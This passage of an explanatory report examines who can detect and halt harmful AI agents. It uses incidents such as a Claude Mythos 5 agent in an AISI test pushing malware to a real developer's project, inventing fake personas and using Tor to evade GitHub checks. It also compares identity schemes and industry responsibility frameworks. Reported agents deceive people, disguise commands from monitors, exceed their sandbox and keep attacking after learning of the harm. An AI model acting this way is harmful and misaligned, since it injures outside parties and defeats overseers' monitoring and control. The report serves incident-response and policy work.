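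On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which agents had posted images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reports that the links were not publicly listed and that the images came from people who had not opted out of having their data used for training. OpenAI could stop its agents from posting more, but it had to ask the hosting companies to take down the existing images. Most, but not all, were gone by the time of the announcement. Telling the people affected may be even harder, because OpenAI strips names and contact details from user data before training. This protects users' privacy but makes it difficult to work out whose images leaked.

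OpenAI said it had notified dozens of outside organisations, but Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, objected to how it notified his government. According to Albanese, agents broke into a government health data portal in June, and OpenAI discovered this in August and reported it on 10 September by emailing a general government inbox. He told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that this was unacceptable. An email to a general inbox may not reach anyone who can investigate, and this one arrived about three months after the break-in.

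Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI confirmed an earlier incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki, only after Reuters had written about it. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. Casar complained that OpenAI's reply to Congress did not name any law enforcement body or government agency it had told about the Hugging Face incident, whether voluntarily or because the law required it. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents, in which it promised to lean towards openness "even when significance is uncertain". But two people familiar with the review told Reuters that the company kept it tightly closed and that company lawyers shaped it.

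### New rules for stopping a run

OpenAI has since changed how its staff respond to alerts. It now monitors models' reasoning and actions during far more of its research, and calls in staff at any hour for the most serious alerts. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. On 27 June, responders let a run continue after confirming that the suspicious activity was real. Under the new rule, they would be expected to pause such a run if the alert counted as serious.

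The company is also drawing up clearer rules on who may stop a run, isolate a system, coordinate notices to outsiders and approve a restart. The rule on restarts would have mattered on 7 July, when the evaluations resumed and the leaders of the response still did not know about the message board.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company made the estimate after studying the attack in detail, and in June it did not act on an alert that came two weeks before the breach. The records may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their commands in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts examined, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors use. The two findings may concern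 different records, but a monitor that relies on an altered transcript could miss the behaviour it is meant to detect.

The 30-minute rule also depends on being able to stop the run. When OpenAI announced the rule in August, it was still building company-wide tools to find and halt evaluations, and a system to end them automatically if staff did not respond to an alert.

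## Who did the stopping in incidents that involved several companies?

OpenAI filled three of the five roles when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Two weeks later, the roles were split in an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. A student and a software maintainer kept an agent's malicious code out of a real project, and AISI shut the test down within an hour of noticing a problem, without needing the model's maker to act.

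### AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. Staff ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI was the deployer and, because it ran the agents in its own research environment, also the agent platform. Anthropic and OpenAI were among the model providers.

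AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests, which it is allowed to do as a trusted testing partner. Model providers usually rely on those filters to interrupt attacks automatically, so without them someone at AISI or among the people under attack had to notice what was happening.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 looked for a way into the simulated network from outside. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) explains how it came to attack a real developer by mistake. The agent had found a domain name in the test environment's records, and the developer's email address used the same domain. It concluded that infecting the developer's software would give it control of the target. It then opened a GitHub account and proposed a change containing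 hidden malware to one of the developer's projects, a network scanner called myNetwork.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, spotted the malware. He was looking for projects to work on after more than 20 unsuccessful internship applications, according to Reuters (2026). He posted a warning on the project's page. The agent replied that the change was harmless, then created a second account, posing as an engineer in Germany named Lena Brandt, to support its claim. Demir began to doubt himself, but he tested the code, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot about it and stood by his warning. The creator of myNetwork rejected the change "for security reasons".

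Demir took some risk in testing the code. A diagram from AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) describes on his blog, shows that the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment where he ran it. If he had opened the file on his ordinary computer, he might have given the agent access to that too while trying to expose it.

Demir and the maintainer could protect the project but could not stop the agent, which also sent emails under false names and planted hidden instructions for AI coding tools in a second project. Demir thought he was dealing with a human hacker until AISI contacted him, so he had no reason to look for an organisation running an AI agent.

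GitHub could do more, because it controlled the accounts. SC Media reports that GitHub suspended one agent's account after the agent created several malicious repositories, and that the agent appealed. GitHub also told Reuters that it had suspended the fake personas in the myNetwork discussion. But agents could still use GitHub after an account was suspended, because they shared accounts and used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get past GitHub's sign-up checks and open new ones.

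### How AISI ended the runs

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged the agent's use of Tor to send data out of a test machine. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious change on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI also suspended its own staff's access to the models Mythos 5, Mythos Preview, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

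AISI could make all of these halts itself, without contacting a supplier or establishing who was entitled to act, which is a large part of why the response took only an hour. That hour doesn't include the time before the alert. The agents' unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July, so the first may have come about three days before anyone at AISI knew. AISI had no system designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran, and it acknowledges that one could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. An agent that attacked the same project without using Tor might have gone unnoticed even longer.

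AISI's intervention may not have ended the worst run. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a summary of later analyses by AISI and Anthropic, reports that the agent kept attacking until it reached its token limit, a cap on how much text the model may process in one run. If so, a preset limit stopped the most harmful agent, and AISI's staff stopped the others. Such a cap works even when nobody is watching, but it takes effect only after a set amount of text, however much harm the agent has done by then. The attack timeline that Willison describes covers 34.5 hours.

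Ending the runs also left the agents' material on GitHub. One agent had posted public messages there offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Agents in other runs found and used these. AISI therefore needed GitHub's help to remove the material and notify the users the agents had contacted. Similarly, key material in OpenAI's Artifactory server let new agents regain access after earlier ones had gone.

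AISI notified GitHub, the maintainer, Demir, Anthropic and OpenAI, and published its report on 4 August, a week after the alert. It could find the people affected fairly easily because it had a full record of what its agents had done. Its staff reviewed more than 212,000 messages. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the Cabinet Office, which oversees AISI, did not immediately answer when asked whether anyone had contacted the police about possible computer misuse offences.

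### Telling the agent to stop

The agent learned from Demir's public warning that somebody had recognised its code as malware, but it carried on and changed its explanation. AISI later tested whether better information would have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI's researchers returned to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change. A model can take in only so much text at once, so an agent on a long task periodically replaces the record of its earlier work with a written summary. The researchers added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let the model continue with simulated tools and no internet connection.

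After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not said, when asked directly, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. With 16 additions, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

An explicit prohibition therefore worked most of the time, but three failures in 25 are far too many for an emergency stop. It might work better in the deployer's original instructions, where a model's limits are normally set. The experiment also gives an affected service little reason to expect that an agent will stop when told about the harm it is causing. Five other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently continued an attack in circumstances where, if asked, they would answer that it would harm real people.

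Newer Claude models attacked less often. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the models behaved cautiously because they recognised they were being tested. A deployer would need to know which explanation is right before relying on a model's restraint instead of halting it.

### What Anthropic could see

Anthropic seems to have learned of the attack from AISI, a customer it had allowed to test hacking with the filters off. Anthropic would therefore have expected AISI to request malicious code. To tell an attack on a real developer from an attack on a simulated one, it would have needed to know where AISI's test network ended.

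The model's reasoning could also mislead a monitor. Mythos 5 often wrote, on poor evidence, that the maintainer was a simulated character. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of an earlier incident in its own tests, in which its monitor would probably have missed the problem because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

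Anthropic supplied a smaller model that summarizes Mythos 5's reasoning. The Record reports that at one point this model appeared to refuse, writing that it would not help with plans for social engineering or taking over accounts, and then resumed the summary. The refusal had no effect on the agent, but a refusal like this could serve as a warning if it were set up to alert a person.

Anthropic's main contribution came afterwards, too late to help contain the attack. The two organisations agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the complete transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. Sharing the transcripts helped both sides understand the attack. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026), published on the same day in October as AISI's analysis, counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 went beyond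 the test. AISI's total is ten because it includes a run that used OpenAI's model.

### Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic was slower to discover what its models had done in four of its own tests. An outside partner had built the test environments, which were supposed to contain the agents, but in each case a configuration error connected the model to the internet. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and they broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic was both the model provider and, because it was testing its own models, the deployer.

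Nobody seems to have noticed the incidents at the time. Anthropic disclosed three of them on 30 July 2026, the earliest from April. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic tried to contact all three organisations, and the two it reached had not detected the activity. Irregular, a security firm involved in the tests, told Axios that its own investigation was continuing.

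Anthropic had found the three incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model might have had internet access. The search missed some transcripts that belonged in that group. In August, staff found them while preparing files for an outside review, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. Software checked about 481 million transcripts for web addresses and other signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

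In the AISI incident, an outsider saw the attack as it happened and the deployer's security tools detected it within days. In this one, the affected organisations noticed nothing, and the company with the records did not check them for months. By then, no agent was still running. Anthropic says it has since notified everyone affected, which at least lets them fix the weaknesses the models used and check for anything left behind.

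The division of work may have contributed to the delay. A company that hires a specialist to build a sealed test environment may reasonably assume that the specialist has checked that it is sealed, while the specialist may expect its client to watch what the models do. It is unclear from the published accounts which company should have checked the connection. Either could have found the error by trying to open an ordinary website from inside the test.

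### When the deployer is the attacker

A model provider is better placed to stop an incident when the deployer is hostile. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity that it later identified as a spying campaign run through Claude. It published its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, on 13 November.

The spies were the deployer in this case, so asking the deployer to stop would have been useless. A target could defend its own systems, but the spies could still use Claude against others. Anthropic controlled the accounts the spies used to reach Claude, so it could cut off their access without help from them or their victims. The spies could still keep any data or passwords they had already stolen, and could switch to another company's model or an open-weight one.

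Anthropic detected this campaign itself but apparently learned of the 2026 attack from AISI. That would make sense if Anthropic mainly monitors for customers who misuse a model. AISI had permission to test hacking, and the danger came from the model going beyond what its operator wanted. A provider that watches only for malicious customers will miss incidents like that one.

The table compares the three cases.

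| | AISI's test, July 2026 | Anthropic's tests with an outside partner, 2026 | Spying campaign, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | Demir saw the malicious code; AISI's security monitoring saw the Tor traffic | Anthropic, by searching old transcripts | Anthropic |
| Who halted what | The maintainer refused the code; GitHub suspended accounts; AISI ended all runs | Nobody intervened while the agents were active, as far as is known | Anthropic disrupted the campaign |
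| Who heard about it | GitHub, the maintainer, Demir, Anthropic and OpenAI, then the public | The affected organisations and the public | The public, through Anthropic's report |
| How long it took | Up to about three days before the alert, then one hour to end the runs | Incidents from April made public on 30 July; one from January found in August | Detected in mid-September; made public on 13 November |

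### Perez's count of 1,213 incidents

Three cases are too few to show how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, or who usually does it. Perez's broader incident study used two language models, working separately under rules fixed in advance, and found that somebody stopped the system in 241 of 1,213 incidents.

Purely technical stops were uncommon. Of the 241 stops, Perez attributes 34 to cut-offs at the infrastructure layer (the computing and network services a system runs on) and 32 to stop mechanisms built into the system itself. Together they make up just over a quarter of the stops and about 5 per cent of all the incidents. Built-in mechanisms alone ended fewer than 3 per cent of incidents.

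The sample probably exaggerates how often nobody stops a harmful system. It consists of recorded harms, and an agent that someone stops before it does damage may never appear in a public record. If the retailer's employee had noticed the second order for paper towels and closed the program, nobody would have reported an AI incident. The record also misses harms that nobody notices. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into would have had nothing to report if Anthropic had not contacted them. A journalist may also describe the harm and leave out how it ended, so a news story that mentions no stop doesn't prove that none took place.

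Using two models guards against the quirks of either one, but it cannot correct for gaps in the reports given to both. Because of those gaps, the models could agree on every case and still be wrong about whether someone intervened.

There is very little evidence about AI agents. Perez found that agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means for a stop, which were missing in 30 cases, while legal authority was missing in five. But only six of the 30 cases involved software agents, and the rest involved other kinds of autonomous system. Software agents may well be harder to stop than to regulate, but six cases are too few to establish that, and recoding two of them would change the proportion by a third. The finding is therefore a weak argument for building better controls for software agents before writing new laws.

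Classifying failures as a lack of authority or a lack of capacity also leaves out what went wrong in the AISI and Anthropic tests. AISI had the authority and the means to end its runs, and did so within an hour of the alert, but for up to three days before that it did not know it needed to. Perez's wider theory covers this problem because it separates the evidence that justifies a stop from the power to carry one out. However, a count of missing powers and controls cannot show how often a party had the authority and the means to stop its agent but did not know the agent was doing harm.

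## How can an affected service find someone able to stop the agent?

The supplier in the paper towel example can refuse the orders itself, but it needs the retailer, the platform or the model provider to stop the agent. It must first work out who they are from the traces the agent leaves.

### What the supplier can see

The supplier can identify the retailer from the customer account, but often can't identify the agent platform. If a manager connected the platform through OAuth, the supplier's records should show which program holds the token, although the staff watching the orders may not know where to look. If the manager instead created a key on the supplier's website and pasted it into the platform's settings, the records show only the retailer.

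The orders also arrive from an internet address, which often belongs to a cloud company that rents machines to many businesses. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft internet standard, that the cloud company and the business renting the machine may both publish the address as their own, with little to connect the two. Requests usually carry a User-Agent string, a line of text naming the program that sent them, but any program can send any name. Ten orders a minute suggest that software is placing them, but a faulty stock-control script would produce the same pattern as an AI agent.

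None of these traces reveals the model, since only the platform's software contacts the supplier.

An outsider has even less information about who runs an agent when the agent uses its own email account. Shapira and colleagues gave their agents ProtonMail addresses and ran them on machines rented from Fly.io, some using Anthropic's Claude Opus and others the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. Anyone who received an unwanted message from one of these agents could have complained to ProtonMail, which could close the account but not stop the agent. The researcher who owned the agent could stop it, but the message would not necessarily include that person's name.

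### Where the supplier can complain today

Cloud companies, internet providers and email services generally have an abuse desk, which handles complaints about customers who send spam or attack others. Public registers of internet addresses usually list a contact, so the supplier could find the right desk in minutes. The desk can see who rents the machine and can forward the complaint or disconnect the machine. Here the platform rents it, so disconnecting it might also stop other customers' agents. The desk may also decline to act, since duplicate orders from a valid account look more like a commercial dispute than abuse.

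Another channel is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which someone who finds a software flaw reports it privately and gives the maker time to fix it before publishing the details. OpenAI reported to JFrog this way in July. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that 18 of its 30 agents had a disclosure programme or a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws. If the supplier knew which platform was involved, it could reach the platform's engineers this way. But these programmes often allow weeks or months for a repair, and the staff who read the reports may have no power over a customer's running agent.

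Many countries also have a national incident response team that collects reports of cyber incidents and helps organisations deal with them. Such a team may already know whom to call at a large AI company, and the company is more likely to take its call seriously than a stranger's. This would greatly help a victim in Hugging Face's position, facing an unknown attacker who works through several companies. However, most of these teams advise and coordinate, and they have to put serious attacks first, so a flood of paper towel orders would be a low priority.

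Some civil society groups collect reports about AI incidents, but *Infrastructure for AI Agents* observed in 2025 that nothing committed governments or companies to respond to those reports.

### Giving each session an identifier

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes that every session of an AI system should have its own ID, much as every aircraft has a tail number. The ID would contain a unique string of characters and could link to information such as a description of the system, its earlier incidents, and the IDs of any agents that it created or that created it. The ID would be issued by the company that runs the system for its users, which is the platform in the paper towel example.

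The agent would present its ID to every service it used. If it began to malfunction, each service could block it and report the ID to the platform, which would investigate, end the session if necessary and tell the user. Each supplier issues its own token, so cancelling one stops the agent only at that supplier, and suppliers can't use their tokens to tell that they are dealing with the same agent. If five suppliers each reported a few odd orders under a shared ID, the platform would have good reason to look at that session.

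The links between IDs are useful when one agent creates others. Chan and colleagues imagine a fraudster whose agent sets up several more, run by different companies, to make scam telephone calls. If the telephone company records an ID with each call, investigators can trace the calls back to the original agent. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might manage this with internet addresses alone, but it would probably take longer.

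A service also has to know that an ID is genuine. An attacker could alter an ID on its way to the supplier, invent one in the platform's name, or copy a real one and attach it to a different agent. Encryption protects against alteration, and digital signatures protect against invented IDs. To prevent copying, the issuer has to tie the ID to the particular message the agent sends.

Chan and colleagues leave to future work the case where one company runs a system for a second company, which modifies it and offers it to its own customers. Many business agents, including the retailer's, work this way. The platform could issue the ID because its software sends the orders, but the model provider would recognise the ID only if the platform also attached it to each request to the model.

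### Signing the agent's requests

Meunier and Major's draft, part of an effort called Web Bot Auth, offers a way to check who sent a request. The platform creates a pair of matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a fixed address on its website. Its software signs each order with the secret key and includes the web address of the published key. The supplier, or a company that handles its web traffic, fetches the published key and uses it to check the signature. Akamai, one such company, advertises a service that checks signatures and lets each website decide whether to allow, delay or block the sender.

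A valid signature proves that someone holding the platform's secret key signed the message. Meunier and Major stress that it does not prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the order. It does give the supplier a web address that leads to a company, and the supplier can block everything signed under that address. The signature doesn't identify the faulty session, so the supplier would ideally also receive a session ID to quote when contacting the company.

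The draft has no way to revoke a key immediately. If a thief steals the secret key, the platform can remove the matching key from its website, but suppliers may keep using their saved copies until they next check. The draft's sample key file allows them to keep a copy for a day. Someone who intercepts a signed request may also be able to reuse the signature. In its minimal form, the signature covers the supplier's web address but not the contents of the order, so it would work for a different order until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours and encourage signers to include more of the request in the signature.

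### Recording who authorised the agent

The supplier also needs a credential that records the delegation, because a session ID and a signature would not show that the retailer allowed this agent to buy paper towels. The retailer could sign a statement that the platform's agent may order up to 200 cases a day from this supplier until the end of the year. The platform would add its own signature when it gave the task to a session, and the supplier would check both signatures before accepting an order. The retailer could withdraw its permission at any time.

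This would tell the supplier who the deployer and the platform were. It could also make the search unnecessary, because if the supplier enforced the limit of 200 cases, it would accept five orders of 40 cases and refuse the sixth, less than a minute into the loop.

Meunier and Major leave delegation to a later specification, but their draft allows several companies to sign the same request, for example when a person's agent uses a web browser run by another company. The signatures show that the request passed through both the agent and the browser, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

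*Infrastructure for AI Agents* discusses a related idea, identity binding, which links an agent to a legally accountable person or company. It compares this to a car's number plate, which lets the authorities identify the registered keeper without showing the keeper's name to everyone on the road.

### An emergency contact who has to answer

Knowing the platform's name is of little use if nobody there responds outside working hours. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a small file in which the operator of a signing agent describes the agent. The file can give the agent's name, its purpose, how many requests to expect and a list of contacts, typically email addresses. The list is optional, and its definition does not require anyone to read the messages. Australia's government made a similar complaint about a warning that OpenAI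 emailed to a general inbox, although that warning came from the AI company rather than going to it.

The *Index* gave the makers of the 30 agents four weeks to correct their entries, and 23 per cent had responded in any form by publication. A request to check facts is much less urgent than a report of an agent out of control, so this response rate is weak evidence of how companies treat emergencies, but it does show that a published address does not guarantee a reply.

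A useful emergency contact would be a person on call who can look up a session by its ID and is allowed to end it. The contact would need a deadline for answering, and the supplier would need someone else to try if the deadline passed. Guerreiro and colleagues also describe registries, which are lists of agents that websites can consult. A registry could create a modest duty to answer without new legislation by testing the contacts and removing companies that don't respond.

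Suppose the supplier notices the duplicates at minute 20 and the platform's engineer ends the session at minute 30. The supplier receives 300 orders, compared with 800 when it had to go through the retailer. Blocking the credential at minute 22 would have limited the total to 220, so the supplier should do that first and then call, mainly to protect the next supplier on the agent's list.

| Remedy | Who issues it | Who checks it | Who can withdraw it | What the supplier learns |
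|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session ID | Platform | Supplier | Platform | Which session placed the order |
| Signed request | Platform | Supplier, or a company handling its web traffic | Platform, after a delay; the supplier can block the signer at once | Which web address vouches for the sender |
| Delegation credential | Retailer and platform | Supplier | Retailer | Who authorised the agent, and to do what |
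| Emergency contact | Platform | Supplier or a registry, by testing it | Platform | Whom to call |

### How many agents identify themselves

At the end of 2025, few agents clearly identified themselves to the websites they visited. According to the *Index*, seven of the 30 agents had published a stable User-Agent string and a list of their internet addresses, which websites could use to recognise them. Six presented themselves as the ordinary Chrome browser and used home or local internet addresses, so their requests looked like a person's. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. For 21 agents, the *Index* found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI.

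Finding the right company does not help if it cannot stop the agent. The makers of 20 agents documented a way to pause or stop them. Four agents that act autonomously had no documented stop option: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. Some business platforms offered only a way to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment, so even with a session ID, they could not stop just that session. The researchers relied on public documents and did not test the products, so some of these agents may have controls that are not publicly documented.

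Signing has spread since then, but there is no independent count to compare with the *Index*. CHEQ, a security company, reports that Shopify announced signing in May 2026, that Google began signing requests from its bots in June, and that Amazon has added support to one of its agent products. These announcements do not show what share of agents' requests carry a signature. Cloudflare, which sells protection against bots, attributes 57.4 per cent of requests for web content in June to automated systems, according to PPC Land. That figure includes all kinds of automated software, so it can't be used to estimate the number of AI agents.

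The standard is behind schedule. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, set up a working group for Web Bot Auth. *web-bot-auth*, a guide to the protocol, gives 30 April 2026 as the group's target for submitting finished specifications. The group adopted its first working document only in September, according to specification.website's *Web Bot Auth*. The card with the contact list is still a proposal by three authors, and the group has not adopted it.

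The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026, with agent identity, authorisation and security among its priorities. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) lists a request for information on securing agents, with comments due on 9 March, and a concept paper on agent identity, with comments due on 2 April. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of a 10 November conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The session covered that feedback and NIST's next steps, which suggests that a finished identity standard is still some way off.

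### Privacy, impostors and honest agents that services turn away

An agent's ID could reveal a lot about its user. Chan and colleagues warn that shops could follow an ID from site to site, as they do with cookies, and that a hacker or a government could obtain the records linking IDs to people. A new ID for every session would reduce tracking but make a recurring fault harder to spot. Meunier and Major advise that a signing key should represent a company or a role instead of an individual. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the user's identity and release or use it only when necessary. That should be enough in an emergency, because the supplier doesn't need the user's name if the intermediary can pass on a warning.

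False reports are another danger, since a rival could file one to get the retailer's agent stopped. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* expects agents to become good at writing convincing false reports, and suggests checking the identity of whoever files a report. The platform can also compare the reported session and times with its own logs, and pausing one session while it checks disrupts little. Accusing a user calls for more care. Chan and colleagues say that an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation, because someone may have stolen or forged it.

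People who want to do harm will not identify themselves. Meunier and Major designed their system for honest senders, and anyone can abandon one web address and start again under another. An agent that has escaped its operator's control poses a similar problem. In the attack on Hugging Face, a signature could have pointed to Modal's customer, which was itself a victim. Identification is therefore much more likely to help with a malfunctioning purchasing agent than with a break-in. Chan and colleagues suggest that services could demand an ID for risky actions, such as large payments or telephone calls. This would block agents without an ID, although a criminal might use somebody else's.

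Honest operators also have a reason to hide their agents, because a service that recognises an agent can refuse it. According to the *Index*, Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because its Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an AI assistant fetching a page for its user works "just like a human assistant". In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) accept that a service may need to keep out agents that overload it or expose other people's data, but point out that it can use the same power to protect its business from competition. They propose protected access for agents that meet certain conditions, including the account holder's explicit permission, a way to withdraw it, records that others can audit and limits on request rates. Services could still refuse agents that do not meet these conditions.

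This plan depends heavily on whoever does the certifying. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that the sites TRUSTe certified were less trustworthy than the sites it didn't certify.

People who run their own agents could also be shut out if services demand IDs that only large companies issue. Chan and colleagues suggest issuing IDs to them through an automatic service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which made it easy for websites to get security certificates. They also recommend that services keep admitting agents without IDs, perhaps with tighter limits, such as one order a minute.

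## How do industry frameworks divide incident response?

An emergency contact who gets a call from the supplier still needs to know whether their company is responsible for stopping the agent. In mid-2026, two industry groups published frameworks meant to settle such questions in advance. Both extend the cloud industry's shared responsibility model with roles for the companies that supply models and agents.

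### CoSAI's five layers

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is a project in which technology companies develop guidance on AI security. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which its governing board approved on 26 May, divides an AI system into five layers. The table lists the parties accountable for each layer and who they would be in the paper towel example.

| Layer | What it covers | Accountable parties | In the example |
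|---|---|---|---|
| AI Business and Usage | Policies, regulation and staff training | Organisation using the system | Retailer |
| AI Information | Data the system learns from or uses | Organisation and model provider | Retailer and model provider |
| AI Application | The agent's program, connections and safety controls | Application developer and agentic provider | Agent platform |
| AI Platform | Services and machines that run the model | Cloud or platform provider, and model provider | Model provider and any cloud company it uses |
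| AI Model Provider | Training, testing and documenting the model | Model provider | Model provider |

The platform company fills two roles in the third layer because it wrote the purchasing agent and also supplies the software that runs it.

CoSAI's main rule is that "there should be exactly one accountable party per activity to prevent overlaps." The accountable party answers for the result. Another party may be "responsible", meaning it does the work, and others may support it. A layer can have two accountable parties without breaking the rule, since each layer contains several activities. But CoSAI advises that, for highly autonomous agents, the agentic provider should share accountability for the agent's behaviour with the application developer. That is hard to reconcile with the rule unless one company fills both roles, as in the example.

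The customer's share of the work depends on how it obtains the agent. CoSAI describes four main arrangements: the customer can buy a finished application such as ChatGPT, build an application on a managed AI platform such as AWS Bedrock, build agents on a specialised platform such as CrewAI Enterprise, or run everything itself on rented machines. Its share grows in roughly that order. The buyer of a finished application sets policies and business rules, and the provider supplies the safety systems. A customer that rents only machines must supply its own safeguards and monitoring.

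CoSAI's summary chart is confusing because it marks every layer as managed by the provider in all four of these arrangements, even where it also gives the customer full accountability. The detailed tables in the appendix are a better guide.

### Detection, containment and notification under CoSAI

CoSAI warns that companies blame each other when nobody has assigned owners for detection, containment and repair. Yet its responsibility tables have no rows for detecting an incident, containing it or notifying anyone. The question "Who owns detection, containment, eradication, and lessons learned?" appears only in a sample prompt that readers can give to an AI model along with the framework, and two companies in the same chain could easily get different answers.

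Other duties in the framework partly fill the gap. For detection, users are to report "issues or anomalies detected during use", organisations monitor how agents use their tools, and agentic providers supply monitoring that the application developer configures. In the example, the employee who ordered the paper towels would have to report the duplicates, but may have closed the window after typing the instruction.

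CoSAI is more specific about containment, requiring every autonomous agent to have "immediate human intervention capability". Application developers build the means to override the agent, and organisations decide when to use it and train their staff. If the retailer built its own agent on a specialised platform, the retailer would be the application developer. But CoSAI also lists override mechanisms among the platform's tasks in that arrangement, so each company could reasonably expect the other to build them.

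CoSAI's example of an intervention plan has five levels. After a policy breach, senior AI operations staff should pause the agent within a minute. After a safety violation, the agent should be halted within ten seconds on the authority of an "Incident Commander". An executive orders an emergency shutdown if there is an "existential risk". CoSAI does not specify which company employs the incident commander. Presumably the retailer does, since the organisation sets the override policy, but a retailer may have nobody in that post. Ten seconds is also barely enough time for a person to read an alert, let alone telephone the platform. For the most autonomous agents, CoSAI recommends testing the kill switch every month or after each deployment, which would at least show whether the ten-second target is realistic.

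CoSAI makes the AI platform provider responsible for "providing platform-level incident notification", apparently to its customers, and for committing to response times. It defines AI platform providers as companies that supply computing infrastructure or access to models, so in the example the duty falls on the model provider or its cloud company. Neither would have anything to report, because the fault is in the purchasing agent's own software and their services are working normally.

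### The Cloud Security Alliance's Agent Owner

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation that publishes security standards, takes a different approach to accountability. Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026), released on 22 June, builds on the organisation's AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of 247 security objectives. The matrix divides these objectives among five supply-chain roles:

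| Role | In the example |
|---|---|
| Cloud service provider | Any company renting machines to the others |
| Model provider | Model provider |
| Orchestrated service provider, which connects and manages models | Agent platform |
| Application provider | Agent platform |
| AI customer | Retailer |

Guidance for the matrix often gives several of these companies the same task. In its chapter on audits, Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) advises model, application and orchestrated service providers to commission an independent assessment every year and choose people to fix the problems it finds. Giving them all the same task works well for audits because each company can examine its own systems, but it would be a poor way to assign an urgent halt because each company might wait for the others.

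Agent 3SRM adapts the matrix to agents in three main ways. It maps the objectives onto ten layers of an agent's design, so a company can see who secures each part. It sets out chains of accountability for agents that pass work to other agents, as the purchasing agent might if it asked a second agent to compare prices. It also introduces an "Agent Owner", who bears "ultimate, non-delegable accountability for all agent actions".

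In the example, the Agent Owner would most likely be the retailer. It could hire the platform to watch for runaway loops, but it would still be accountable if the platform missed one. CoSAI, by contrast, shifts accountability for agents' behaviour from the organisation towards the application developer and agentic provider as agents become more autonomous. The organisation remains accountable for setting the agents' limits and deciding when people should intervene.

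Making the retailer the single owner gives the supplier one company to call in an emergency, and the supplier already knows the retailer from its customer account. But the retailer may be unable to end the program, and CoSAI's approach puts more of the duty on companies that can. A sensible arrangement would require the retailer to answer the supplier's call and the platform to act on the retailer's request within minutes.

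### Applying both frameworks to the paper towel orders

The next table shows whom each framework names for three urgent tasks. The second column is based on the summary that the Cloud Security Alliance published with its model. That summary describes the Agent Owner's accountability but does not assign individual response tasks.

| Task | CoSAI | Cloud Security Alliance, in its summary |
|---|---|---|
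| Halt the agent | Platform builds the override; retailer decides when to use it | Agent Owner is accountable; nobody named to carry out the halt |
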